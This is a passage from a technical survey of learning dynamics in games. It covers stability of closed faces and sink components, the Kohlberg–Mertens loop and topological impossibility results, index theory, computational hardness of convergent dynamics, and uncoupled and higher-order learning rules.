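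In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) point out a gap in one step of this proof. The proof assumes that every outside action initially scores far below every inside action, but this is false at some states close to the face. For example, if the row player uses $r_2$ with probability 0.9998 and $r_1$ and $r_3$ with probability 0.0001 each, $r_3$ scores below $r_2$ but the same as $r_1$. The argument therefore proves convergence from a large region, but not from a full neighbourhood of the face.

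Cauvin and colleagues instead compare the outside action with the player's current average payoff. Near a closed face, the outside action earns less than this average, so under exponential weights its probability shrinks from every nearby state. They use this to prove the equivalence in continuous time when random shocks affect the payoffs that players observe. If the shocks affect how players imitate one another rather than the observed payoffs, strong enough noise makes every pure state stable in any game.

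In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove that closed faces are asymptotically stable in continuous time without noise, for both projection and steep penalties.

### Resilience, a weaker requirement

The equivalence concerns play that starts near a face. Boone and Mertikopoulos also prove a result for every starting point, which uses a weaker property. A closed set $S$ is resilient if for every player $i$ and every deviation $x_i$ there is some state $x^*$ in $S$ with

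$$u_i(x^*)\ge u_i(x_i;x^*_{-i}).$$

For each possible deviation by a player, a resilient set contains a state where that deviation is unprofitable, though it may be profitable at other states in the set. If the random errors are small enough relative to the step sizes, the limit set of regularised learning is resilient with probability 1 in every game. If the limit set were not resilient, one fixed deviation would eventually outperform the player's actual play by a constant margin in every round. A nonnegative measure of the distance between the player's scores and that deviation would then decrease without bound, which is impossible. When play converges to a single state, that state must therefore be a Nash equilibrium.

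Larger resilient sets can be quite unreasonable. Boone and Mertikopoulos adapt an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, ⅔ | 0, 0 | 0, −⅓ |
| B | ⅔, 1 | ⅔, ⅔ | −⅓, 0 | −⅓, −⅓ |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, −⅓ | 1, 1 | 1, ⅔ |
| D | −⅓, 0 | −⅓, −⅓ | ⅔, 1 | ⅔, ⅔ |

B always earns ⅓ less than A, and D always earns ⅓ less than C. Suppose the players use a common signal to play (B, B) half the time and (D, D) half the time. Each earns ⅔ on average. A player who always chose A would earn 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the others, so ½ on average, and the same holds for C. No fixed action averages more than ½, so both players have negative regret even though they use only dominated actions.

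The face spanned by B and D is also resilient, because any mixture of A and C earns at most ½ against either B or D. The theorem on resilience therefore does not rule it out as a limit. But the face is not closed under better replies, since a player at (B, B) gains by switching to A, and this does rule it out. The same conclusion follows from the scores, because with full information B's score falls behind A's by $\gamma_n/3$ in every round.

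### Graphs of profitable deviations

Closed faces are products, since they allow every combination of the chosen actions. Play can also settle on sets that leave out some combinations, such as the cycle in Shapley's game, which uses all actions of both players but only six of the nine combinations. These sets can be described with a graph that has one node for each combination of pure actions. An arrow leads from one node to another if they differ in one player's action and the switch raises that player's payoff. A sink component is a group of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which each node can be reached from every other by following arrows. Its content is the union of the faces whose corners all lie in the group.

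Suppose that in Shapley's game the player favored in a cell of the cycle gets 2 there, the other gets 1, and both get 0 in the remaining three cells. The six cells of the cycle then form the only sink component, and its content is a loop of six edges.

Biggar and Shames's *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink component of the game's response graph. A game therefore has at most as many minimal attractors as sink components. They conjectured that the two match one-to-one, which holds, for example, if every sink component spans a single face. Their *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) shows that the only attractor of a two-player zero-sum game is the content of its sink component. In one 3×3 example, the sink component includes all combinations of pure strategies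 except one, so the attractor is a three-dimensional part of the boundary of the four-dimensional state space. The attractor of a zero-sum game depends on the direction of the arrows in the response graph, not on the size of the payoffs.

The conjecture fails in general, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) show in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. One of their examples contains a small game for three players with two actions each, 0 and 1. Each player gains 1 by switching from 0 to 1 if the other two choose the same action, and loses 1 if they choose different ones. From $(0,0,0)$ arrows lead to the three nodes where exactly one player chooses 1. Nobody wants to leave these nodes, so no sequence of arrows reaches $(1,1,1)$. But if all three players choose 1 with the same probability $w$, the replicator dynamic becomes

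$$\dot w=w(1-w)(1-2w)^2.$$

The variable $w$ rises towards $\tfrac12$ when it starts near 0, and to 1 when it starts just above $\tfrac12$. Any attractor that contains $(0,0,0)$ must therefore contain the midpoint and $(1,1,1)$. Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this game in a larger one that has two sink components, each containing one of the two corners, but only one attractor.

In this example all three players change their mixtures at once, which single arrows cannot represent. Abbadi and colleagues find the same problem in a game with three players and two actions each, under every regularised learning rule in the class they study. The only closed set other than the whole game spans three faces of a cube. Near the centre of one of these faces, the third player gains by moving off it, and play leaves the set before the other two players reach another face.

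Payoff sizes can restore stability. For a set $H$ of nodes, Abbadi and colleagues compare each node $\beta$ in $H$ with each node $\alpha$ outside it, and require that

$$\sum_i\big(u_i(\alpha_i;\beta_{-i})-u_i(\beta)\big)\le0.$$

Each term is what one player gains by switching alone from $\beta$ to their action in $\alpha$. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability of $\alpha$ grows at a percentage rate equal to the average of this sum over all nodes $\beta$, weighted by their current probabilities. Near the content of $H$, almost all the probability is on nodes in $H$, so the average is at most slightly positive. If $H$ is also closed under better replies, the total probability of nodes outside $H$ falls when play is near the content, so the content is an attractor.

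In the version of Shapley's game above, take $\beta=(1,1)$, where the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1, and the outside node $\alpha=(2,3)$. The row player would lose 1 by switching to row 2, and the column player would gain 1 by switching to column 3, so the sum is zero. The other pairs also give zero or less, so the loop of six edges is an attractor. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a closed face where the condition fails, because one player would lose 3 and the other would gain 5, but the face is stable by the equivalence theorem. Biggar and Papadimitriou have a similar test for two-player games that checks only 2×2 parts of the table. Nobody has yet found a condition on pure actions that identifies exactly the stable sets.

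### When the only closed set is the whole game

In matching pennies, one player gains by switching at each pure strategy profile, so better replies cycle through all four profiles. The only set closed under better replies is therefore the whole game. One may object that a criterion that selects every state has no predictive value.

However, no sharper prediction of this kind is available for regularised learning. Abbadi and colleagues prove that if arrows connect all nodes in both directions, the only attractor under steep penalties is the whole state space. This agrees with the recurrence of the replicator dynamic in matching pennies. Cauvin and colleagues show that even with noise, no proper face is stable and attracting in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, although the noise pushes play towards the boundary on average. Boone and Mertikopoulos see a trade-off here between how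 robust a prediction is and how informative it is.

The criterion is informative in many other games. A game is weakly acyclic if from every node some sequence of profitable switches leads to a pure equilibrium. If such a game has no ties, its minimal attractors are exactly its strict equilibria. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Johnston and colleagues that almost all games with a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic when there are many players with few actions each.

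This reply only partly succeeds, because play can be more predictable than the closed sets suggest. In the zero-sum game with rows T, M and B, arrows connect all six nodes, so the whole game is the only closed set. Yet the replicator dynamic approaches the segment of equilibria in which the row player plays T whenever all actions are in use at the start. The segment is also Lyapunov stable, because the remoteness from each equilibrium never rises. It does not show up in the graph because it contains no pure state. Cauvin and colleagues show that with noisy payoffs play can converge only to pure equilibria. This game has none, and the segment no longer attracts play.

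Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a 2×3 game with the same discrepancy. The column player's second action strictly dominates the third, so the third dies out from every interior starting point. But at one node the third action is better than the first, and the arrows connect all six nodes. A path that starts with the column player almost entirely on the first action can therefore move far towards the third before the second replaces the third. The closer the path starts to that node, the longer this can take, so no single time bound holds for all starting points and the smaller set is not an attractor.

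## Equilibrium sets that no dynamic can make globally attracting

No continuous, deterministic dynamic can guarantee a strong form of convergence to equilibrium from every starting state in every game, because in some games the shape of the equilibrium set rules it out. The state space has no holes, so a set that attracts all of it in this strong sense cannot have holes either.

### A loop of equilibria

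The standard example comes from Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 paper on strategic stability. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **R** | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| **M** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game is symmetric, and L is never worse than M or R. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies. By switching entirely to L, the row player would gain $2x_My_L+x_Ry_R$ and the column player $2x_Ly_M+x_Ry_R$. A state is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

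$$x_Ly_M=x_My_L=x_Ry_R=0.$$

Each action of the row player excludes one action of the column player. If the row player uses one action, the column player can mix the two that remain, and if the row player uses two, the column player has only one left. The equilibria therefore form six edges, which join into a closed loop through the states (L,L), (L,R), (M,R), (M,M), (R,M) and (R,L).

If the column player uses both L and R, then L is the row player's only best reply, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Under the best-response dynamic, play therefore moves straight to the equilibrium (L,L) from every state in which both players use all their actions. But the loop is not Lyapunov stable. Suppose both players start with 98% on M and 1% each on L and R, close to the equilibrium (M,M). After 0.69 units of time, each plays L about half the time and could gain 0.49 by switching to L entirely.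 Play has left the loop and is crossing its middle to reach (L,L) at the opposite corner.

### Why the loop cannot attract everything

A better dynamic might pull every state to some nearby part of the loop and keep it there. Suppose a continuous dynamic leaves every equilibrium at rest and, for each positive distance, there is a single time after which all paths are within that distance of the loop.

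We can stretch a rubber sheet across the loop, for example by joining each point of the loop to the uniform mixture with a straight line. The sheet lies inside the state space because the state space is convex. Every point of the sheet then moves with the dynamic. The rim stays where it is, since it consists of equilibria. The sheet may stretch and fold, but it cannot tear, because the dynamic is continuous. After the deadline, the whole sheet lies in a thin tube around the loop, which is impossible because a sheet whose rim runs once around such a tube must cross the hole in the middle.

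Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*. If the state space is compact and can shrink continuously to a point, as every convex set can, then a compact set of rest points that attracts all states uniformly in time has no holes of any dimension. It therefore cannot be a loop or a hollow sphere. The theorem also covers rules that change over time, and rules with memory if the memory ranges over a compact set without holes and has the same fixed value at every target state. The equilibria of zero-sum and contractive games form convex sets, so this obstacle does not arise there.

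Milionis and colleagues proved the first complete theorem of this kind for games in their 2022 preprint. They showed that no continuous, memoryless dynamic has exactly the loop as its chain recurrent set, the set of states to which play can return with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. If one did, Conley's theorem would supply a function that is constant on the loop and decreases along play everywhere else, and the loop would attract all states uniformly.

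The published version, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), starts from the Lyapunov function. It requires every equilibrium to be a rest point and the function to be constant on each equilibrium component. No dynamic for the Kohlberg–Mertens game has such a function, whether time is continuous or discrete. The proof uses the fact that if a dynamic moves two closed neighbourhoods into their own interiors and shrinks both to the same attractor, they must have the same holes. If such a function existed, the whole state space and a thin tube around the loop of equilibria would be two such neighbourhoods, but the tube has a hole and the state space has none. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin stated a similar result in 2012, even for differential inclusions, but did not give a complete proof.

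So under every continuous dynamic for this game, some state outside the loop is chain recurrent. Play may cycle, come to rest at a state that is not an equilibrium, or travel from one part of the loop to another. The 2022 preprint adds that if the loop attracts nearby states under a reversible dynamic, there must be a rest point that is not an equilibrium. A simple picture of this is a disc whose boundary attracts every point except the centre, which is at rest.

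The theorem is consistent with every path converging. On the unit disc, let every point move upwards at speed $1-x^2-y^2$. The rest points are exactly the boundary circle, and every path converges to one of them. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently raised this example with Milionis and colleagues as a possible counterexample. But a path that starts just above the bottom of the circle travels to the top, and small jumps can then take play back down along the circle, because every point there is at rest. The whole disc is therefore chain recurrent.

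### The index of a component

An older test, based on a whole number called the index, shows that the Kohlberg–Mertens loop cannot attract even all nearby states under dynamics that follow the players' incentives.

Under a dynamic that rests only at equilibria, an isolated equilibrium typically has index $+1$ if nearby play moves away from it in an even number of independent directions, and $-1$ if that number is odd. In the one-population coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, play moves away from the pure equilibria in zero directions, so each has index $+1$. It moves away from the mixed equilibrium in one direction, so the index there is $-1$. The indices of all equilibria in a game add up to $+1$.

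We can define the index of a component with infinitely many points by perturbing the dynamic slightly so that only isolated rest points remain, then adding up the indices of those near the component. The sum does not depend on the perturbation, and Demichelis and Germano prove in *On the indices of zeros of Nash fields* that it is essentially the same for all dynamics. In *The Index +1 Principle*, McLennan (2016) explains why this holds for dynamics under which no player moves towards a lower payoff and only equilibria are at rest. A weighted average of two such dynamics also has these properties, so we can gradually turn one into the other without creating new rest points.

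The Euler characteristic is a number that describes the shape of a set. For a set divided into corners, edges and faces, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, with the signs continuing to alternate in higher dimensions. A point has Euler characteristic 1, and so does a segment ($2-1$) or any other convex set. The surface of a cube has $8-12+6=2$, and a loop of six edges has $6-6=0$.

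*From evolutionary to strategic stability* (Demichelis and Ritzberger 2000, published in a journal in 2003) shows that if a component is asymptotically stable under at least one dynamic in which no player moves towards a lower payoff, its index equals its Euler characteristic. Near a stable component, the dynamic eventually brings every state in some neighbourhood close to the component. We can gradually deform this motion into a map that sends every state in the neighbourhood into the component and leaves the component's own states fixed. The deformation does not change the index, and the index of the resulting map is the component's Euler characteristic.

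The Kohlberg–Mertens loop is the game's only equilibrium component, so its index is $+1$, but its Euler characteristic is 0. Because these differ, no dynamic of this kind makes the loop asymptotically stable.

The test also explains the entry game. The equilibrium with entry is strict and has index $+1$, so the segment without entry has index 0. The segment's Euler characteristic is 1, so it is unstable under every dynamic of this kind, not only under the replicator and best-response dynamics. This is consistent with the perturbed versions of the game, where the segment is replaced either by a strict equilibrium with index $+1$ and a mixed one with index $-1$, or by no equilibrium at all.

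A loop can pass the test. McLennan describes a game by Balkenborg and Vermeulen in which all players get 0 if they all choose the same action and 1 otherwise. With two players and three actions, the equilibria are the uniform mixture and all states in which the players' choices never coincide. If we swap the names of the row player's actions L and M, these states form exactly the Kohlberg–Mertens loop. The loop is asymptotically stable in this game because the common payoff has its maximum there. The uniform mixture, which has no counterpart in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, has index $+1$, so the index of the loop is 0, the same as its Euler characteristic.

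According to Demichelis and Ritzberger, a slight change in the dynamic can remove every rest point near a stable component whose Euler characteristic is 0, such as a loop. Play then stays near the loop but never comes to rest. If the Euler characteristic is not 0, the component contains a strategically stable set, so dynamic stability implies a form of the stability that Kohlberg and Mertens sought.

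### When an index of +1 is enough

An equilibrium can pass the index test and still be unstable under every dynamic that follows incentives. In 123 Coordination, play moves away from the mixture of all three strategies in both available directions, so its index is $+1$. But the potential is lowest at this mixture and never falls under such a dynamic, so no path that starts elsewhere can converge to it.

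This kind of failure is exceptional. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) recounts Roger Myerson's conjecture that the index helps determine which equilibria can persist in a familiar setting. An equilibrium is learnable if it is stable under some dynamic that moves towards better replies. Hofbauer announced in 2003 that an equilibrium of a generic two-player game is learnable if and only if its index is $+1$, but he never published a proof. The "only if" half follows from Demichelis and Ritzberger's theorem. Songzi Du's *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* proved the "if" half in June 2026 for generic symmetric games with a single population.

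The proof uses the fact that payoffs push play away from an equilibrium with index $+1$ in an even number of directions. We can group these directions into pairs and add a rotation within each pair. The rotation is permissible because moving at right angles to the payoff differences does not lower the average payoff. If the payoffs are not symmetric, a strong enough rotation turns the outward push into an inward spiral. An equilibrium with index $-1$ has an odd number of these directions, so one cannot be paired.

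In 123 Coordination the payoff matrix is symmetric, so rotation does not make the mixture of all three strategies learnable. The mixture would be learnable if strategy 1 earned 0.1 instead of 0 against strategy 2, but Du's construction would need a rotation more than 90 times as strong as the movement towards better strategies, and it is hard to imagine a population that behaves like this. An index of $+1$ is therefore only weak evidence for an equilibrium, though an index of $-1$ is good evidence against one.

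### Nearby games and approximate equilibria

The earlier objection that games with a continuum of equilibria are rare also applies to this game, because the loop depends on ties between payoffs that almost any slight change removes. For games with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues describe a convergent dynamic in which every state moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the sum of the players' possible gains. The distance to that equilibrium falls along every path, and play stops only at equilibria.

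They respond to the objection by looking at approximate equilibria, states in which no player could gain more than some $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of the Kohlberg–Mertens game form a thickened loop for every $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. The hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. The uniform mixture becomes an approximate equilibrium when $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.11, because each player could gain $\tfrac13$ there in the table's units, which is 0.11 after rescaling. Games with slightly different payoffs also have a thickened loop of approximate equilibria, provided $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the change in payoffs. So the impossibility extends to a set of games of positive measure.

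This reply proves less than it may seem to, because it requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point. A player who could still gain 0.05 would therefore never move. Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than the one for exact equilibria. A dynamic that passes through the thickened loop and stops at an exact equilibrium violates the assumption, but it does what we would want from a learning rule. The straight-line dynamic does this in the perturbed games.

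### How much convergence to demand

The theorem also depends on a strong notion of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, arrange the possible requirements by strength:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Every path converges to a Nash equilibrium. |
| B | A holds, and some function of the state falls along every path outside the equilibria. |
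| A⁺, B⁺ | A or B holds, and every equilibrium is a rest point. |
| C | B⁺ holds, and the function has the same value at all equilibria in a component. |

A point moving round a circle at speed $1-\cos\theta$ shows the difference between A and B. Every path converges to the rest point, but no function can decrease all the way round the circle and return to its starting value. The upward motion on the disc satisfies B⁺, because the negative of the height decreases along every path, but it does not satisfy C. Requiring every equilibrium to be a rest point adds no restriction, since we can multiply the speed by a function that is zero exactly at the equilibria.

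The impossibility theorem rules out global attraction only for C. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the straight-line dynamic that aims at (L,L) satisfies B⁺. It moves states near (M,M) across the middle of the loop, and their distance to (L,L) decreases throughout.

The argument for C is that small errors can otherwise keep play moving forever. They could push play along the loop from (L,L) to (M,M), and from there the dynamic returns it to (L,L) across the middle. A Lyapunov function that is constant on the loop would rule this out.

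But whether errors do this depends on their direction. Suppose that under the best-response dynamic a small fraction $\delta$ of revisions go to a random action. L is still the only best reply whenever all actions are in use, so play converges to a state in which M and R each have probability $\delta/3$. McLennan predicts that people will not settle on any one equilibrium in games where no component passes the index test. This example suggests that the prediction is too strong, because play here is easy to forecast even though the loop as a whole is unstable.

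The theorem does not apply to random or discontinuous rules either. Milionis and colleagues note that even a rule that jumps to a uniformly random state in each round will eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though this can take time exponential in the size of the game.

### First-order equilibria

In November 2026, Soleymani and colleagues applied their general theorem to games in which players choose points in a box and payoffs need not be concave. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium, and researchers often look for first-order equilibria instead. At a first-order equilibrium, no player can raise their payoff at a positive rate by starting to move in any direction the box allows.

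In their main example, one player chooses $x$ and the other $y$, both in the cube $[0,1]^3$. The first player maximises and the second minimises

$$u(x,y)=\phi(x)+\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2,\qquad \phi(x)=x_1x_2-x_1x_3+x_2x_3-x_2.$$

The second player's first-order condition holds only at $y=x$. There, the squared distance has no first-order effect on the first player's payoff, so $x$ must be a point where $\phi$ cannot increase to first order within the cube. These points are the centre of the cube and a loop of six edges that passes through every corner except $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$.

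Soleymani and colleagues conclude that no continuous, deterministic rule that rests at every first-order equilibrium can make the full set of these equilibria attract all states uniformly, meaning that for each distance from the set, one deadline works for every starting state. So under such a rule, no continuous function that is zero exactly on this set can decrease everywhere else. They extend the result to approximate first-order equilibria and to an open set of nearby quadratic games.

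The conclusion is correct, but proving it in this example does not require the loop. The set has two separate pieces, and a connected state space cannot shrink into disjoint neighborhoods of them while both stay fixed. The same argument applies to the three equilibria of a coordination game.

A rule that satisfies the analogue of requirement C does exist here. Let $x$ climb $\phi$ as steeply as the cube allows, and let $y$ follow with $\dot y=x-y$. Then

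$$V=-\phi(x)+\|x-y\|^2\quad\text{changes at the rate}\quad \dot V=-\|\dot x-\dot y\|^2-\|\dot y\|^2.$$

So $V$ decreases everywhere except at the first-order equilibria. It is 0 on the whole loop and $\tfrac14$ at the isolated point. As in the game with the stable loop above, the extra point in the middle makes convergence possible. The general theorem matters more for sets like the Kohlberg–Mertens loop, which are connected but have a hole.

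### The cost of computing a convergent dynamic

The straight-line dynamic is a poor model of learning because defining it requires already knowing an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask for dynamics that are locally tractable, meaning that a computer can find the next step from any state in time polynomial in the size of the game. No known dynamic is both locally tractable and convergent in every game, even in the weak sense of A.

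The difficulty of computing equilibria may explain this. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. These problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that solves all of them. If one existed, P would equal PPAD, which most researchers doubt.

Biggar and colleagues show that P would equal PPAD if the straight-line dynamic were locally tractable in every game. An algorithm could compute the direction of motion at a single state, then search the line in that direction for an equilibrium. In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions on that line are quadratic inequalities in one variable, which are easy to solve.

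They also construct a less trivial convergent dynamic for games without degeneracies, which always have an odd number of equilibria. Parallel walls through every second equilibrium divide the state space into rooms with one equilibrium inside each. Play on a wall moves to the equilibrium on that wall, and play inside a room moves towards the equilibrium inside it, with a correction that makes the motion continuous at the walls.

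If the game has only one equilibrium, there are no walls, and the motion points straight at it from everywhere. If there are several, the correction makes the motion at a randomly chosen state almost never point exactly at an equilibrium. Local tractability would therefore give a fast randomised test of whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so the test would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with errors in one direction only. Most researchers also doubt that NP = RP.

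Their most general theorem concerns Lyapunov functions and uses the class PLS, which contains the problems that reduce to local search. In local search, a fast rule tries to replace each candidate with a better one, and the task is to find a candidate at which the rule stops. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that the class CLS consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS.

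If every game had a convergent dynamic and a Lyapunov function for it, both easy to compute, then finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem, since each step would lower the function until play stopped at an equilibrium. The search could still take exponentially many steps. PPAD would then lie in PLS and therefore equal CLS, which researchers generally consider false.

This helps explain why the Lyapunov functions in earlier sections, such as the largest possible gain $G$, work only for special classes of games.

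The formal theorem is narrower than this summary suggests. It assumes that play moves in discrete steps between states with a limited number of digits and reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps. Most learning dynamics only approach equilibrium, so covering them would require a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria.

Without the Lyapunov function, the corresponding statement is the Impossibility Conjecture of Biggar and colleagues, which holds that if every game has a locally tractable dynamic that converges in the sense of A, then P = PPAD. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not settle the conjecture, because play could take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium even if each step is easy to compute. As of early December 2026, no proof or refutation seems to have appeared.

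Biggar and colleagues also show that an obvious way to prove the conjecture would fail, namely finding an equilibrium quickly by querying a supposed convergent dynamic at a moderate number of states. In their "Proving Game", an adversary answers each query with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which the questioner could have computed alone. Afterwards the adversary constructs a dynamic that agrees with all these answers and moves straight to an equilibrium everywhere else. If P ≠ PPAD, there are always games in which the questioner learns too little to find even an approximate equilibrium. A proof would therefore have to use more than the dynamic's answers, such as the structure of the program that computes them.

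## Obstacles in multi-agent learning

A differential inclusion can easily satisfy the assumptions of the theorems about sets, but agents that learn at the same time, each from its own rewards, may violate five of those assumptions.

| Assumption | What changes when agents learn together |
|---|---|
| One function falls along every path | Each agent pursues its own payoff, and no common quantity need improve |
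| The target set is known | Agents do not know one another's payoffs, so they cannot compute the equilibria |
| The law of motion is fixed | Future payoffs shift as the other agents learn |
| Paths are bounded | Probabilities are bounded, but prices and other quantities may not be |
| Errors average out | Some rules turn symmetric noise into a lasting bias |

### Learning from one's own payoffs

A dynamic is uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on their own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The replicator and best-response dynamics are uncoupled, and so is any algorithm that trains only on its own rewards. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. The proof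 does not require players to move towards better replies, and assumes only that the dynamic is smooth, that it depends on current strategies alone, and that small deviations from the equilibrium shrink exponentially.

Their proof for finite games uses an example by James Jordan with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for choosing the second when the next player chooses the first, and 0 if the two choices match. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses the first action. If every $a_i$ is 1, the only equilibrium is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

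Player 1's equilibrium probability equals $a_3/(a_3+1)$, the value that keeps player 3 indifferent. A slight change in $a_3$ therefore moves the equilibrium to $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with $y$ close to $\tfrac12$. A convergent dynamic must rest there, so player 1's velocity is zero. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled dynamic gives player 1 the same velocity at this state in the original game. Since this holds for every $y$ near $\tfrac12$, the partial derivative of player 1's velocity with respect to $x_1$ is zero at the original equilibrium. The same argument applies to each of the other players and their own probability. The matrix of partial derivatives therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. Exponential convergence would require that they do.

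Under the replicator dynamic, for instance, $\dot x_i=x_i(1-x_i)(1-2x_{i+1})$, where $x_4$ means $x_1$. Most small deviations from equilibrium grow at a rate of $\tfrac14$, doubling about every 2.8 units of time.

In a second example, two players choose points in a disc, and near the centre each wants to choose twice the other's point. The only equilibrium is at the centre, because the payoffs near the edge rotate each player's target slightly. If the opponent had the same best reply whatever the player did, the only equilibrium would be for the opponent to choose that point and the player to choose the best reply to it. An uncoupled rule must therefore take a player to the best reply whenever the opponent stands still. But when both players move, each aims at a point twice as far out as the other's, so the centre is unstable.

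The theorem holds for any family that contains all games close to one of these examples, so excluding a few awkward games does not help. Each player knows the others' strategies and their own payoffs, which is enough to stay in equilibrium but not enough to reach it. Convergence theorems still hold for special classes of games because knowing the class gives players information about each other's payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's. This link also makes a common Lyapunov function possible.

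Another way around the theorem is to aim for a larger set than the Nash equilibria. Some uncoupled rules converge in every game to the set of correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over combinations of actions such that a player who learns only their own part of the draw has no reason to deviate. Randomness also helps. According to Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one whenever the game has one. For instance, players can repeat their action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best reply, and choose at random otherwise. This rule finds an equilibrium by chance. With two players and ten actions each, random choices hit a given equilibrium twice in a row with probability 1 in 10,000.

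### Rules with memory

The proof for Jordan's game covers only rules whose variables are the current strategies. A higher-order rule also keeps auxiliary variables, such as a smoothed record of past payoffs, and the zero diagonal does not constrain these. Let $p_i$ be the payoff advantage of player $i$'s first action, and let the record $z_i$ follow $\dot z_i=10(p_i-z_i)$. Suppose each player follows the replicator equation with $p_i+20(p_i-z_i)$ in place of $p_i$. The added term is roughly twice the rate at which $p_i$ is rising, so players respond to a forecast of $p_i$. Small deviations from equilibrium then shrink at a rate of about $\tfrac14$, whereas they grow at that rate under the ordinary replicator equation.

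Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for any finite game and any equilibrium that uses every action, there is a learning rule with memory that converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points. The equilibrium must be isolated in a strong sense that holds in almost all games. The same rule also works for games with slightly different payoffs. The equilibrium remains a rest point because the memory reacts only to changes in payoffs. For the proof, Toonsi and Shamma treat each player's memory as a controller that sees only that player's payoffs, and apply known conditions for stabilising a system with separate controllers.

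The theorem allows a different rule for each game, and no single rule works for all of them. Toonsi and Shamma construct two games for four players with the same payoff matrices, in which only the player who affects a given player's payoff changes:

| Player | Opponent in the first game | Opponent in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both games have the same mixed equilibrium. At this equilibrium, as in Jordan's game, a player's velocity does not respond to that player's own strategy. Moving from the first game to the second therefore only exchanges the columns for players 2 and 4 in the matrix of partial derivatives. With two actions per player this is a single exchange, which reverses the sign of the determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so if they all have negative real parts, its sign depends only on the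 number of variables, which is the same in both games. So no rule, with or without memory, can make the equilibrium exponentially stable in both games. The same argument works for any even number of actions per player.

Some equilibria can be stabilised only with a memory that is itself unstable. Take two players who each earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and suppose both deviate equally from the even mixture. For a deviation that grows like $e^{st}$, a memory that reacts only to changes multiplies the payoff advantage by $1+K(s)$, where $K(0)=0$ and $K$ stays finite as $s$ grows. Under the replicator dynamic with this memory, $s$ must satisfy

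$$s=\tfrac12\big(1+K(s)\big).$$

The left side is smaller than the right at $s=0$ and larger for large $s$. Unless $K$ becomes infinite at some positive $s$, the two sides are equal at some positive $s$, so the deviation grows. $K$ can become infinite there only if the memory is unstable on its own.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that stabilising some mixed equilibria requires a learning rule with an unstable memory. Such a memory is a poor model of learning. They ask that a rule find a best reply whenever payoffs settle down, and rules with an unstable memory can fail to do so. These equilibria are therefore reachable mathematically, but hardly anyone would want to use an agent that learns this way.

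### Which mixed equilibria remain learnable

One can ask for less than asymptotic stability instead of adding memory. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) defines uniform stability, a condition on how payoffs vary near a mixed equilibrium. Roughly, under this condition, a broad range of payoff-seeking rules do not drive play away from the equilibrium, although play may circle it without approaching it.

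They prove that if the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, no nearby joint deviation makes every player better off. Here, a player is better off if the current strategy earns more than the equilibrium strategy would against the opponents' current play. This comparison leaves out any part of the payoff that the player cannot influence, because learning rules ignore that part too.

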